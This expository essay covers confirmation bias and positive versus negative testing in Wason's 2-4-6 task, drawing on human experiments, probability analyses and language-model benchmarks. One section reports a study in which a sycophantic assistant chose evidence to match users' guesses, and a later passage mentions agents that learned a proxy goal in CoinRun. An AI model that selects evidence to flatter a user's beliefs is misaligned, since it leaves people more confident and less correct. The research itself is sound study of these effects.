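A more complex version followed in 1978, with 27 objects, many surrounded by invisible boundaries that deflected the particles. Garavan and colleagues recount that most participants still tried to confirm their hypotheses, even though half had been taught extensively about the value of falsification. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis when a result contradicted it ended up further from the laws than when they started.

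Garavan and colleagues tested the advice directly in a still larger artificial universe, with 55 objects. Twenty students spent two hours firing particles and trying to work out the rules. The researchers had trained half of them to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove them, and this half scored significantly worse than the rest. One trained student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. To disprove the idea, he fired a particle from a point that happened to lie inside the boundary, but boundaries deflect only particles that come from outside. After two more shots he dropped the idea. With ten people in each group, the study is weak evidence of how large the harm is, but the example shows how it can happen. A single "yes" to 1-2-10 refutes the hypothesis in the 2-4-6 task, but in a richer environment a failed prediction may mean only that a good hypothesis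 needs correcting.

People can also find contrary evidence without looking for it. Garavan and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Dunbar, who first taught 20 people about genes that switch other genes on, then asked them to explain a system that worked by inhibition. When they tried to confirm the first idea, they got results that didn't fit. Those who found the inhibition made explaining the odd results their new goal. Most of the others stretched the old idea to cover them, and 13 of the 20 still held it at the end.

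### Two rules instead of one

In 1980, Tweney and colleagues stopped asking people to falsify their guesses. Instead, they told people that every triple was either DAX or MED and asked them to find the rule for each. DAX triples were those in increasing order, and MED triples were all the others. The logical problem was the same as Wason's, but 60% of people got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, roughly three times the usual rate. A later study by Gorman, Stafford and Gorman used a harder rule, "three different numbers", and 88% of people succeeded with the DAX and MED instructions, compared with 21% with the usual ones.

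People who had to find two rules, DAX and MED, made fewer attempts to disconfirm their hypotheses than people who were told to do so in Tweney's earlier experiments. They mostly ran positive tests, but they ran them on two hypotheses. Someone who thinks that MED means "falling numbers" may propose 6-4-2 to confirm it, and also learn from the result what DAX excludes.

People do better at Wason's 2–4–6 task when they have two rules to find, and the labels used for the results don't explain why. Psychologists first suspected the labels because "does not fit" sounds like a failure, while "MED" sounds like something worth knowing about, so people might pay more attention to a MED result. Gale and Ball, in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, compared the two sets of labels and found that people with two rules to find did better under either. Skelton and Tweney (2003), in *Multiple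 Goal Facilitation in a Rule Discovery Task*, replicated this with 30 people and no invented names. Success rose from 33% to 80% when participants had to find both the rule for triples that fitted and the rule for triples that didn't.

Complementarity, the explanation Gale and Ball favoured, can't fully explain the benefit of having two rules. Their idea was that whatever is not DAX must be MED, so learning about one rule tells you about the other. But *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task* (Vallee-Tourangeau and New, 1998) describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit remained even though people were told a triple could be DAX, MED or neither. Skelton and Tweney added a third category, ZIF, expecting the extra load to hurt performance. In the larger of their two experiments with three categories, success rates ranged from 71% to 88% across the four conditions,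 including among people who only had to find the DAX rule. With 65 people in total, the experiment could have missed small differences, but it showed no large drop in success.

The explanation that has held up best is that a second rule makes people interested in triples that don't fit the first, so they explore more widely. Vallee-Tourangeau and New produced a similar effect with only one rule by changing which results people wanted. Participants looked for the rule that determined which mixtures of three chemicals were lethal. Half wanted to kill plague-carrying rats, so they hoped for mixtures that fitted the rule. The other half wanted to cure elephant calves of a parasite without killing them, so they hoped for mixtures that did not fit. In both stories, 2-4-6 was lethal and the rule was "any increasing sequence". Eight of the 31 people in the rat group found the rule, against 16 of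 31 in the calf group. The calf group also tried more mixtures (12.3 on average against 7.5), and 62% of theirs did not fit the rule, compared with 33% in the rat group. People in the calf group were still looking for the results they wanted, but those results helped show them where the rule stopped applying.

Wide exploration helps most when it varies the feature the rule depends on. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Gale and Ball gave people an example of MED alongside the usual example of DAX, 2-4-6. About 75% found the rule when the MED example was 6-4-2, compared with about 34% when it was 9-8-1 and about 20% when it was 4-4-4, which was no better than in the ordinary task. The triple 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 only in direction, which is what the rule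 is about, whereas 4-4-4 draws attention to whether the numbers are equal. So asking people for two rules does not guarantee success if the examples draw attention to a different feature.

### Thinking in opposites

Gale and Ball's helpful example depended on an experimenter who already knew that direction mattered. An agent with a real task needs a method that works without this knowledge. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught people to list the properties of the example, name the opposite of each one and test a triple that had it. The training used shapes, so it gave no hints about numbers. If all the shapes had straight sides, for example, the learner would try curved ones. If these also fitted the rule, the rule did not require straight sides.

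For 2-4-6, the same procedure suggests trying odd numbers, then uneven steps, then a falling sequence. Each of these reverses one property of 2-4-6, so it is a negative test of any hypothesis that includes that property. People can think of these tests without doubting their hypothesis, because they only need to know the opposite of a property such as "even".

Of the 60 people with this training, 78% found the rule within three attempts, compared with 37% of the 60 without it. The difference was greatest at the first attempt, when 27 trained people and three untrained people succeeded. Among the trained people, 95% tried a falling triple at some point, compared with 60% of the others. However, the trained people took longer to reach the answer.

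The training might have worked just by making people look closely at 2-4-6. To check this, Branchini and colleagues added a group in 2025 who listed properties but not opposites. Only 38% of them found the rule, so looking closely was not enough. The opposites group also proposed fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, but their triples were more varied. Both the 2023 and 2025 papers report that 47 of 60 people in the opposites group and 22 of 60 in the untrained group found the rule. The two papers may share participants, so it is safer to count them as one result than as a replication.

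The method also works only if the right property is on the list. Someone who never notices that 2-4-6 is ascending won't think to try 6-4-2.

### When the answers may be wrong

In all these versions of the task the answers were reliable, so a single unexpected "yes" was decisive. In *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, Gorman (1986) told groups of four that up to 20% of the answers they received might be wrong, though none were. The warning alone removed the advantage that a disconfirming strategy had shown in the earlier group experiment. About 60% of the time, groups protected their hypothesis by dismissing the results against it as errors. The rest of the time they correctly concluded that there were no errors, but repeated so many experiments to make sure that they had too little time left to test their hypotheses. The few groups that succeeded tried to disconfirm their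 hypotheses and also repeated experiments.

When answers can be wrong, an agent should sometimes repeat a test. Suppose it favours "even numbers rising by two" over "any rising triple" by 34 to 1, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. A "yes" to 1-2-10 has a probability of 0.2 under the narrow rule and 0.8 under the wide one, so each "yes" shifts the odds towards the wide rule by a factor of four. The agent needs three such answers, which together shift the odds by a factor of 64, before it should prefer the wide rule. This assumes that errors are independent. If the same fault corrupts every answer about 1-2-10, asking again gives no new evidence, and the agent should try a different triple.

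Gorman (1989), in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, found that people respond to possible error by running more trials, which limits the damage when trials are easy to run. When he restricted the number of trials and made each result depend on earlier ones, people who had heard that errors were possible solved the problem less often than those who had not. In a separate experiment, he made 20% of the answers actually wrong, and success fell even though people took more time and repeated more triples.

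### When an assistant chooses the examples

People increasingly look for evidence by asking an AI system, which may choose examples to suit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A "sycophantic" assistant tends to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Participants started with the triple 2-4-6 and tried to find the hidden rule, which was "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, stated their hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The assistant then supplied the next triple instead of letting them propose one, so the experiment isolates what happens when somebody else selects the evidence.

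An example is no evidence for the narrower of two rules if it would have appeared under either, as with Wason's choice of 2-4-6. If someone guesses "even numbers rising by two" and an assistant picks 8-10-12 to match the guess, the person will still count it as strong support unless they realise why it was picked.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *d*₀ be the first example. A person states a hypothesis *h*\* with probability *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀), and the assistant draws a new example *d*₁ from those that *h*\* would produce. Averaged over the hypotheses people might state and the examples they might then see, belief in any hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

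$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The overall chance of seeing *d*₁ is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀) over all the hypotheses. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. As a group, people get no closer to the truth, but each person sees examples that match their own guess and grows more confident in it. The only bias in their reasoning is the false assumption about where the examples came from.

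| How the assistant chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the person's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Freely, with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% | not given |
| To match the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary assistant found the rule a fifth as often as people given random examples, and they ended up slightly more confident than they began. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose assistant was told to match their guesses. Every participant worked with some kind of assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better alone. It also lasted only three rounds, and most people failed even with random examples.

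Triples chosen to contradict the guess led to only about half as many discoveries as random ones. One likely reason is that they stayed too close to the guess. If a person guessed "increases by two", the assistant might show 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still rises in equal steps. A random triple of even numbers is usually neither in ascending order nor evenly spaced.

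## Which tests can expose a wrong guess

In Wason's task, only a triple that broke the guess, such as 1-2-10, could expose the mistake. But suppose an agent guesses "numbers rising by two" when the hidden rule is "even numbers rising by two". Then 1-2-10 gets the expected "no", and only a triple that fits the guess, such as 1-3-5, exposes the mistake. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) showed that the better test depends on how the cases that fit the guess overlap with those that fit the true rule. They concluded that positive testing, which means trying cases that fit the guess, is often the quicker way to discover that a guess is wrong, even though it looks like a fault in Wason's task.

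### Five relations between guess and rule

H is the set of cases that fit the guess, and R is the set that meet the true criterion. A positive test uses a case in H, so it can only reveal that H includes cases outside R, while a negative test uses one outside H and can only reveal that H leaves out cases in R. The two sets can be related in five ways, shown here for the guess "numbers rising by two".

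| Relation | Example of R | Can a positive test falsify H? | Can a negative test falsify H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H equals R | Numbers rising by two | No | No |
| H lies inside R | Any rising triple | No | Yes: 1-2-10 gets a "yes" |
| H contains R | Even numbers rising by two | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| H and R partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 8-2-4 gets a "yes" |
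| H and R share nothing | Falling numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |

When H equals R, every test result agrees with H, but this proves H right only if the agent can check every possible case. The last relation is impossible once the agent has an example that fits both H and R, as 2-4-6 does here.

A 2001 experiment by Rossi and colleagues, which Branchini and colleagues describe, changed how people's guesses related to the hidden rule without changing how people tested them. It presented 2-4-6 as a counterexample to the rule, "decreasing numbers". Many people concluded that the even numbers were the problem and guessed "ascending odd numbers", although no triple fits both that guess and the rule. When they proposed triples such as 3-5-7 to confirm the guess, they got a "no". This group got more than four times as many "no" answers as people who did the usual task, and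 over half of the group got the rule right at their first announcement. They also proposed almost twice as many triples, so extra effort may explain part of the improvement.

Wason's arrangement, with H inside R, is only one of the five, but it also occurs outside the laboratory. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), which presents a set of rule-discovery games for language models, points out that accepted scientific theories have often turned out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newton's mechanics did after relativity.

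The table also shows why "try to disconfirm your guess" is ambiguous advice. It can mean testing cases that should fail if the guess is right, or running whichever tests are most likely to prove the guess wrong. In Wason's task, both meanings lead to the same tests. But if H contains R, someone who tests only cases outside H will never discover the mistake. Klayman and Ha think Wason and Wetherick were partly arguing past each other because they had not separated the two meanings.

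### How often each test works

An agent cannot see which relation holds without already knowing R, but it may have a rough idea of how common successes are. Klayman and Ha show that this is often enough to choose between the two tests.

Suppose H and R each admit a share *p* of all possible cases, and a share *o* lies in both. H then wrongly admits *p* − *o* of the cases. Because the sets are the same size, H also wrongly leaves out *p* − *o*. A positive test picks at random from the share *p* inside H, and a negative test picks from the share 1 − *p* outside it, so

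$$P(\text{falsify} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{p-o}{p}, \qquad P(\text{falsify} \mid \text{negative test}) = \frac{p-o}{1-p}$$

The numerators are equal, so the test that draws from the smaller set is more likely to find a mistake. If H is wrong at all, positive tests are more likely to find one whenever *p* is below one half.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents belong in the accountant's folder, and the agent picks 100, of which 60 are right. Here *p* is 0.1 and *o* is 0.06. Checking a random document that the agent picked has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake. Checking a random document that it left out has about a 4% chance, because the 40 missing documents are scattered among 900. Five checks of picked documents therefore have about a 92% chance of exposing the wrong guess, compared with about 20% for five checks of documents left out.

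Klayman and Ha argue that the conditions behind this result usually hold. Most things people try to predict are uncommon (schizophrenia affects fewer than 1% of people), and when a property is common, people tend to study the cases that lack it. If 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would look for what made the other 20% immune. People can also reasonably assume that H is about the right size, since few would take seriously a theory of schizophrenia that applied to half the population.

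H and R need not be exactly the same size. If H admits a share *h* of cases and R a share *r*, the two probabilities become (*h* − *o*)/*h* and (*r* − *o*)/(1 − *h*). If R admits 10% of cases and H only 5%, positive tests are still the better choice as long as less than about 94% of H lies inside R. A guess can therefore be much too narrow and still be easier to refute by testing cases it admits than cases it rejects, provided that it wrongly admits some cases.

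Sometimes one kind of mistake matters more than the other, however likely a test is to find it. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director mostly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people, so the director should check people who passed. A doctor screening for a serious infectious disease mostly wants to avoid missing a case, so the doctor should check people who tested negative. When feedback contains errors, some results will contradict even the best possible rule. Klayman and Ha therefore subtract the rate of these unavoidable contradictions from each test's chance of contradicting the guess, then compare what remains.

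### What goes wrong with 2-4-6

Wason's rule is also a minority property. Of the million ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are rising, or about 16%. Positive tests ought to do well, but the guess is not remotely the right size. "Even numbers rising by two" admits 48 triples, all of which rise. With *h* and *o* both equal to 0.000048,

$$P(\text{falsify} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{48-48}{48} = 0, \qquad P(\text{falsify} \mid \text{negative test}) = \frac{161{,}700-48}{1{,}000{,}000-48} \approx 0.16$$

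No number of positive tests will expose this guess. A random negative test has about a one in six chance of exposing it, so running four gives a slightly better than even chance that at least one will.

People don't choose negative tests at random. Someone who doubts whether the numbers have to rise may propose several falling triples, and each will get a "no" that fits both the guess and the rule.

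Random trials have a second use when an agent has no idea how common successes are. If it tries a hundred random triples and about sixteen get a "yes", it learns that the rule admits thousands of times more triples than its guess does, so its guess is too narrow. Random trials are harmless with number triples, but an agent that has to file real documents or send real emails cannot try things at random.

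An agent may be able to start from a known success instead. Klayman and Ha consider a tester who takes a case known to meet the criterion and checks whether the hypothesis admits it, as a researcher might look for the supposed risk factors in a person with a diagnosis. Like a negative test, this finds cases that H wrongly leaves out. But it draws from R, so its chance of falsifying H is (*r* − *o*)/*r*, which is higher than the negative test's (*r* − *o*)/(1 − *h*) whenever *r* + *h* < 1.

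Suppose 60 of the 1,000 documents belong in the folder and the agent's rule, "paid bills", covers 30 of them. If the agent tests a random document from outside its rule, it has a 3% chance of finding one that belongs. If it takes a random document from last year's folder, it has a 50% chance of finding one that is not a bill. In Wason's task, one random rising triple from the experimenter would expose the guess "even numbers rising by two" more than 99.9% of the time. The examples must be new, though, and not chosen to fit the guess.

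### When positive testing is the best policy

These calculations concern one guess at a time. An agent usually wants to find the right criterion, and a result that is consistent with its current guess may still rule out other candidates. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) analyse this search as a game of twenty questions in which every question must have the form "does this case satisfy the rule?"

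When the candidates are equally plausible, the best question is one whose answer would be "yes" under half of them, because either answer then eliminates half. A learner who could keep every candidate in mind would look for such questions and have no reason to prefer positive tests. Navarro and Perfors consider a learner who has only a few candidates in mind, and assume that the candidates are sparse, meaning that the average candidate admits fewer than half of the possible cases.

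Suppose a learner is choosing among twenty equally likely rules, each of which admits a tenth of all cases. A random case will typically satisfy two of them. The answer will probably be "no", which eliminates only those two, and the average number of surviving candidates across both possible answers is 16.4. If the learner instead runs a positive test, picking a case that fits the one rule it has in mind, that case will satisfy about three of the twenty, and on average 14.9 survive. An ideal question would leave ten. Most questions draw too many uninformative "no" answers, and the positive test helps by making a "yes" a little more likely. Navarro and Perfors measure progress by the learner's remaining uncertainty, but counting survivors ranks these questions in the same order.

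Across all possible rules, the average share of cases admitted is exactly one half, because every rule that admits a few cases has a counterpart that admits all the rest. Candidate rules should be sparser than that, and Navarro and Perfors trace this to what makes a category useful, which is that its members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Average similarity is more often extreme when it is taken over a few pairs than over many, so the best categories tend to be small, and so do the worst. For example, mother, father, daughter and son make a good category, while the remaining kinship terms make a mediocre one. When Navarro and Perfors used people's similarity ratings to score all 32,768 possible groupings of fifteen kinship terms, the groupings that passed a demanding threshold were mostly small.

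The advantage of positive tests shrinks as the learner can consider more of the remaining candidates at once, and it disappears when the learner can consider all of them. A person doing the task in their head is unlikely to manage that, but an AI agent that can write twenty candidates into its notes has less reason to test only its favourite.

Navarro and Perfors also assume that the candidates are unrelated, so that whether a triple fits one rule is no evidence of whether it fits another. That seems doubtful once a learner has an example. Every rule that remains possible after 2-4-6 must allow 2-4-6, and many of these rules are special cases of others. The six candidates considered earlier were 2-4-6 alone, even numbers rising by two, any numbers rising by two, equal steps, rising even numbers and any rising triple. The positive test 8-10-12 fits all of them except 2-4-6 alone, so the expected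 "yes" eliminates only one candidate. The triple 1-3-5 fits exactly three, so either answer would eliminate half the list.

Whether 1-3-5 is a positive or a negative test depends on the hypothesis the agent has in mind. It is a negative test of "even numbers rising by two" but a positive test of "odd numbers rising by two". Branchini and colleagues describe a model by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater in which people change one property of their working hypothesis to produce a rival, then propose a triple that fits the rival and so serves as a negative test of the original guess.

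Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, prove a stronger result for a narrower situation. When each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing the event that the current hypothesis predicts maximizes both the information the learner can expect to gain and the chance of falsifying that hypothesis.

The second standard is easy to check with small numbers. Suppose an agent has seen 2, 4, 6, thinks the next number is 8 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.3, and may ask about one number. Asking "Is it 8?" has a 0.4 chance of refuting its best guess, 8, while asking "Is it 10?" has a 0.3 chance. Asking about 10 can never be more likely to refute 8, because 10 is only one of the ways 8 could be wrong.

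The proof assumes that people predict the next event in line with Bayes' rule and test the hypothesis they think most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths report four experiments that support both assumptions. The proof does not extend to Wason's task, because a rule such as "any rising triple" allows many triples, and confirming that one of them fits does not rule out the other rules that allow it.

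### Can anyone try to refute their best guess?

The psychologist Fenna Poletiek argued in 1996 that people cannot make much sense of an instruction to falsify their own hypothesis. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and proposes 5-10-15 expects a "no" because the triple doesn't fit the hypothesis, so a "no" would agree with it. To expect a "yes", they would have to think the hypothesis was wrong, and then it would no longer be their best guess.

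*When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005) describes an experiment in which Poletiek asked people doing the 2-4-6 task to predict the answer to each triple they proposed. She told one group to test in a way that would get their hypothesis rejected. In that group, 54% of the triples didn't fit the person's hypothesis, and the person expected a "no". Another 32% fitted the hypothesis, and the person expected a "yes". The instruction changed which triples people proposed, but in both cases they still expected their hypothesis to survive.

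Cowley and Byrne replied that people can falsify a hypothesis if it is a poor one and belongs to someone else. They asked 64 volunteers to test the guess of an imaginary participant named Peter, who in half the cases believed the rule was "even numbers ascending in twos". When the volunteers knew that the real rule was "any ascending numbers", 90% of their triples broke Peter's guess and were ones they expected to get a "yes". When they did not know the real rule, only 22% were. The 90% challenges Poletiek less than it seems to, because those volunteers already knew the answer and were constructing a counterexample for Peter.

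A second experiment is more relevant to an agent that doesn't know the criterion, because none of its 32 participants knew the rule. All of them tested the same narrow guess, which the experimenters presented either as Peter's or as the participant's own. Negative tests with an expected "yes" made up 32% of the triples for Peter's guess and 7% for the participant's own, but this difference was not statistically reliable. When the guess was presented as Peter's, 62% of participants gave it up, compared with 25% when it was presented as their own, and this difference was reliable.

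Poletiek seems right that nobody can expect their best guess to fail, but they can still look for the test it is most likely to fail. An auditor can start with the accounts where fraud would be easiest and still expect to find them in order. Poletiek and Berndsen (2000), in *Hypothesis testing as risk behaviour with regard to beliefs*, allow for this by suggesting that a tester weighs the chance of getting supporting evidence against how much that evidence would be worth, as a gambler weighs the chance of winning against the size of the prize.

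Suppose an agent gives H a probability of 50%, and two tests will both return "yes" if H is true. If H is false, the safe test still returns "yes" 95% of the time, but the risky test does so only 20% of the time. Overall, the safe test has a 97.5% chance of returning "yes", which would raise the agent's belief in H to just 51%. The risky test has a 60% chance of returning "yes", which would raise the belief to 83%, while a "no" would reduce it to zero. Averaged over the possible answers, both tests leave the belief at 50%, as any test must if the agent reasons consistently. The test more likely to refute H is also the one that could support it most, so an agent can choose it without doubting H.

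### Four predictions about inferred goals

Klayman and Ha wrote about rules, diagnoses and stars, but their set relations apply to any criterion that divides outcomes into passes and failures. The four predictions below are derived from those relations and from how agents get feedback, not from experiments.

If an agent adds a condition nobody asked for, its guess lies inside R and should survive every positive test. For example, it may believe that a document must carry a "paid" stamp because all three of the owner's examples did. Every stamped document for something the business has paid for stays in the folder and appears to confirm the belief, while receipts without stamps sit in the inbox. Klayman and Ha describe a similar trap for a university admissions panel. The panel sees how the students it admitted turn out, but not how the rejected ones would have done, so it may find reasons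 to tighten its criteria but never to loosen them.

An agent can also preserve a restriction by asking a question that assumes it. In studies of how people judge personality, some participants trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way. Similarly, an agent that asks "Which of the stamped documents should I file?" will get a helpful answer that leaves out the unstamped ones.

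Positive tests cannot, as a matter of logic, remove a needless restriction. The empirical part of the prediction is that working agents will run few negative tests, because a negative test means delivering something they expect to be wrong. The evidence would count against the prediction if agents that acted only on their current guess, with no outside information, dropped needless restrictions as often as agents that also tried cases beyond the guess.

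A requirement that the agent has missed should come to light only if breaking it produces a visible failure. The guess now admits too much, so ordinary work can falsify it, but two things have to happen. The agent has to produce something that breaks the requirement, and somebody or something has to report the failure. If the first happens in a share *b* of its outputs and a failure becomes visible with probability *v*, the chance of hearing nothing after *n* independent outputs is

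$$(1 - bv)^n$$

If one document in five breaks the requirement and the owner notices one such mistake in twenty, the agent will have made about ten mistakes after fifty documents, and there is still about a 60% chance that it has heard about none of them. That chance would be about one in 70,000 if the owner noticed every mistake. Meanwhile, an agent that treats silence as approval will grow more confident. If agents with no other source of information, such as project records, corrected missed requirements just as quickly when failures were silent as when they were visible, that would count against the prediction.

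The formulas for random tests can mislead in another way, because an agent tests only the cases that come up. A proxy should therefore go undetected as long as the agent visits only situations in which the proxy and the criterion agree. In the office where every purchase came with a bill and the business had paid every bill, neither positive nor negative tests could separate the two rules, and a thousand successful filings would be no better than ten. The same problem arises in training, as when agents learned the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Only cases that vary in the features on which the proxy and the criterion differ can expose the proxy.

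One way to test this prediction is to give agents more and more practice in situations where the proxy and the true criterion agree, with no other information, and then place them in situations where the two differ. If longer practice steadily moved agents from the proxy to the criterion, the prediction would be wrong. A single agent that followed the criterion would not refute it, because that agent might have favoured the criterion from the start.

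An early success can also entrench a wrong guess. Klayman and Ha note from earlier experiments that people tend to repeat what worked when each trial brings a reward as well as information. Repeating it can be sensible. Suppose an agent's usual method always succeeds, while a method outside its guess has a 20% chance of succeeding and, if it does, will add a tenth of a success to the value of each later task. Trying the new method loses 0.8 of a success on average and gains 0.02 for each remaining task, so it is worthwhile only if more than forty tasks remain. An agent that succeeds at once and has little work ahead of it therefore has good reason to keep its usual method, and will never learn that its guess was too narrow.

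If that is the whole explanation, entrenchment should fade when trials carry no penalty or many tasks remain. If early successes also made the agent slower to accept a plain contradiction, its reasoning would be at fault. To check this, a researcher could give agents the same wrong guess, let it succeed once in some runs and ten times in others, and then show them all the same reliable contrary result. If the agents with ten successes explored as widely before that result as the agents with one, when exploring carried a penalty, and then gave up the guess as readily, early success would not have entrenched it.

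## How language models test guesses about a hidden rule

Working agents may run few negative tests because a failed attempt counts against them. If so, they should run more in a game, where a failed attempt does no harm. Wason's task is such a game, and a language model can play it by typing three numbers and reading the answer. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an early version for models, gave them up to 30 tests and one final guess for each of 50 hidden rules. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the rules. Some models repeated triples they had already tried, although the answers could not change. DeepSeek-v2.5 did so in about ten of its 27 tests per rule. Other models settled on a plausible rule and proposed more triples that fitted it. Two studies from 2026 measured how often models do this and whether it is linked to failure.

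### Wason's game with sixteen rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, each game began with a triple of numbers that fitted four different rules, including the hidden one. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "no number larger than the one before". The model guessed the rule, tested a triple, received a "yes" or "no" on whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 tests. It received no feedback on the guesses themselves. The 80 games covered sixteen rules, with five starting triples for each. A model succeeded in a game if any of its guesses matched the hidden rule, even if it later switched to a different guess.

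A second model turned the latest guess into a short program, which classified each test by checking whether the proposed triple fitted the guess. The study covered eleven configurations, some with a reasoning mode in which the model writes out its thinking before answering.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Found the rule | Right before any test | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
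| Qwen3-8B | off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | off | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

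Every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, ran about two negative tests for every three positive ones.

The Qwen3 results complicate the idea that negative tests bring success. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's success rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. Qwen3-32B's gain came from testing. Without reasoning, it had 18 of the 80 rules right before it tested anything and found eight more through testing. With reasoning, it started with 12 and found another 21.

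Testing did not help GPT-4o. It guessed the rule immediately in nine games, but found no rules in the other 71 despite running about 3,200 tests, roughly 600 of them negative. An unexpected answer helps only if the model detects the mismatch and can produce a better rule.

*Failing to Falsify* reports that models with a higher ratio of negative tests tend to succeed more often. It calculates this separately for models with and without reasoning, and includes runs in which the prompt encouraged wider testing. When the eleven ordinary results in the table are ranked together, the correlation is only about 0.1. Comparisons within each model are also mixed. Ten of the eleven configurations found at least one rule through testing, and six of those ten had a higher ratio in the games they solved than in the games they didn't, while the other four had a lower one.

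With reasoning on, models found between 48% and 92% of the rules about number properties, such as "all prime" or "all end with 1", but at most 40% of the rules about sign, such as "all positive". A model that sees 97-67-37 readily proposes "all prime" and may do so without ever proposing "all positive".

### Examples from inside a broader category

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with words, partly because the 2-4-6 task very likely appears in language models' training text. Their FalsifyBench games use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of categories. In one game, the hidden rule was "they are animals" and the three examples were a bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier (a small primate). The examples came from the narrower category "vertebrate", so the model was likely to start with a guess that was too narrow. Such a guess is reasonable under the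 size principle, because the model had no evidence that the examples weren't a random sample of animals.

On each turn, the model either proposed three new items along with its current hypothesis or made a formal guess. A separate copy of the same model, acting as judge, answered whether all three items fitted the hidden rule or whether the guess was right. Each game ended after a correct guess or 20 turns.

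Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano came last with 12%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78).

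Bertolazzi and colleagues also analysed the 1,200 games one by one with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, accounting for differences in ability between models. The odds of success when all tests were positive were 0.016 times the odds when none were. For a typical model whose judge made no errors, the regression predicts success in about 71% of games if a quarter of the tests are positive, and in about 24% if three quarters are. The judge's mistakes had no clear effect, although the researchers checked only one test and one guess from each game.

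The share of positive tests doesn't show whether a test could have exposed a wrong hypothesis. To check this, GPT-5-Mini compared every stated hypothesis with the hidden rule and assigned the pair to one of the five set relations. For almost all models, on more than half of the test turns, the hypothesis covered some of the cases that fit the rule and no others, so only a negative test could refute it. Llama-4-Maverick refuted its own hypothesis with 18% of its tests, GPT-5.2-Chat with about 50% and GPT-OSS-20B with 59%. Models with higher refutation rates did not always find more rules, since GPT-5.2-Chat found more than GPT-OSS-20B.

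### What models do after each answer

Bertolazzi and colleagues print two complete games by GPT-5.2-Chat. In one, the examples were three sense organs and the rule was "body part". The model guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors" and was told this was wrong. It tried more sense organs, then tested heart, kidney and lung. When it got a "yes" to those, it immediately guessed "anatomical body parts" and won on the seventh turn.

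In the game it lost, the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and the rule was "artifact", meaning anything people have made. These are some of its moves:

| Items tested | Stated hypothesis | Answer | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor, resistor, diode | Components that use electromagnetic coils | Yes | Widened it to electrical or electronic components |
| Gear, spring, pulley | Electrical or electronic components | Yes | Widened it to tangible physical objects |
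| Happiness, freedom, velocity | Tangible physical objects | No | Guessed this rule and was told it was wrong |
| Apple, mountain, table | Words with two syllables | No | Switched to engineering terms |
| Rock, tree, river | Man-made parts of engineered systems | No | Guessed this rule and was told it was wrong |
| Chair, car, computer | Words containing the letter "o" | Yes | Guessed this rule and was told it was wrong |

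Both times the model got an unexpected "yes", it widened its hypothesis in the right direction. It was less careful with an expected "no". The "no" for happiness, freedom and velocity fit "tangible physical objects" and "things people have made" equally well, but the model guessed without trying to distinguish the two hypotheses.

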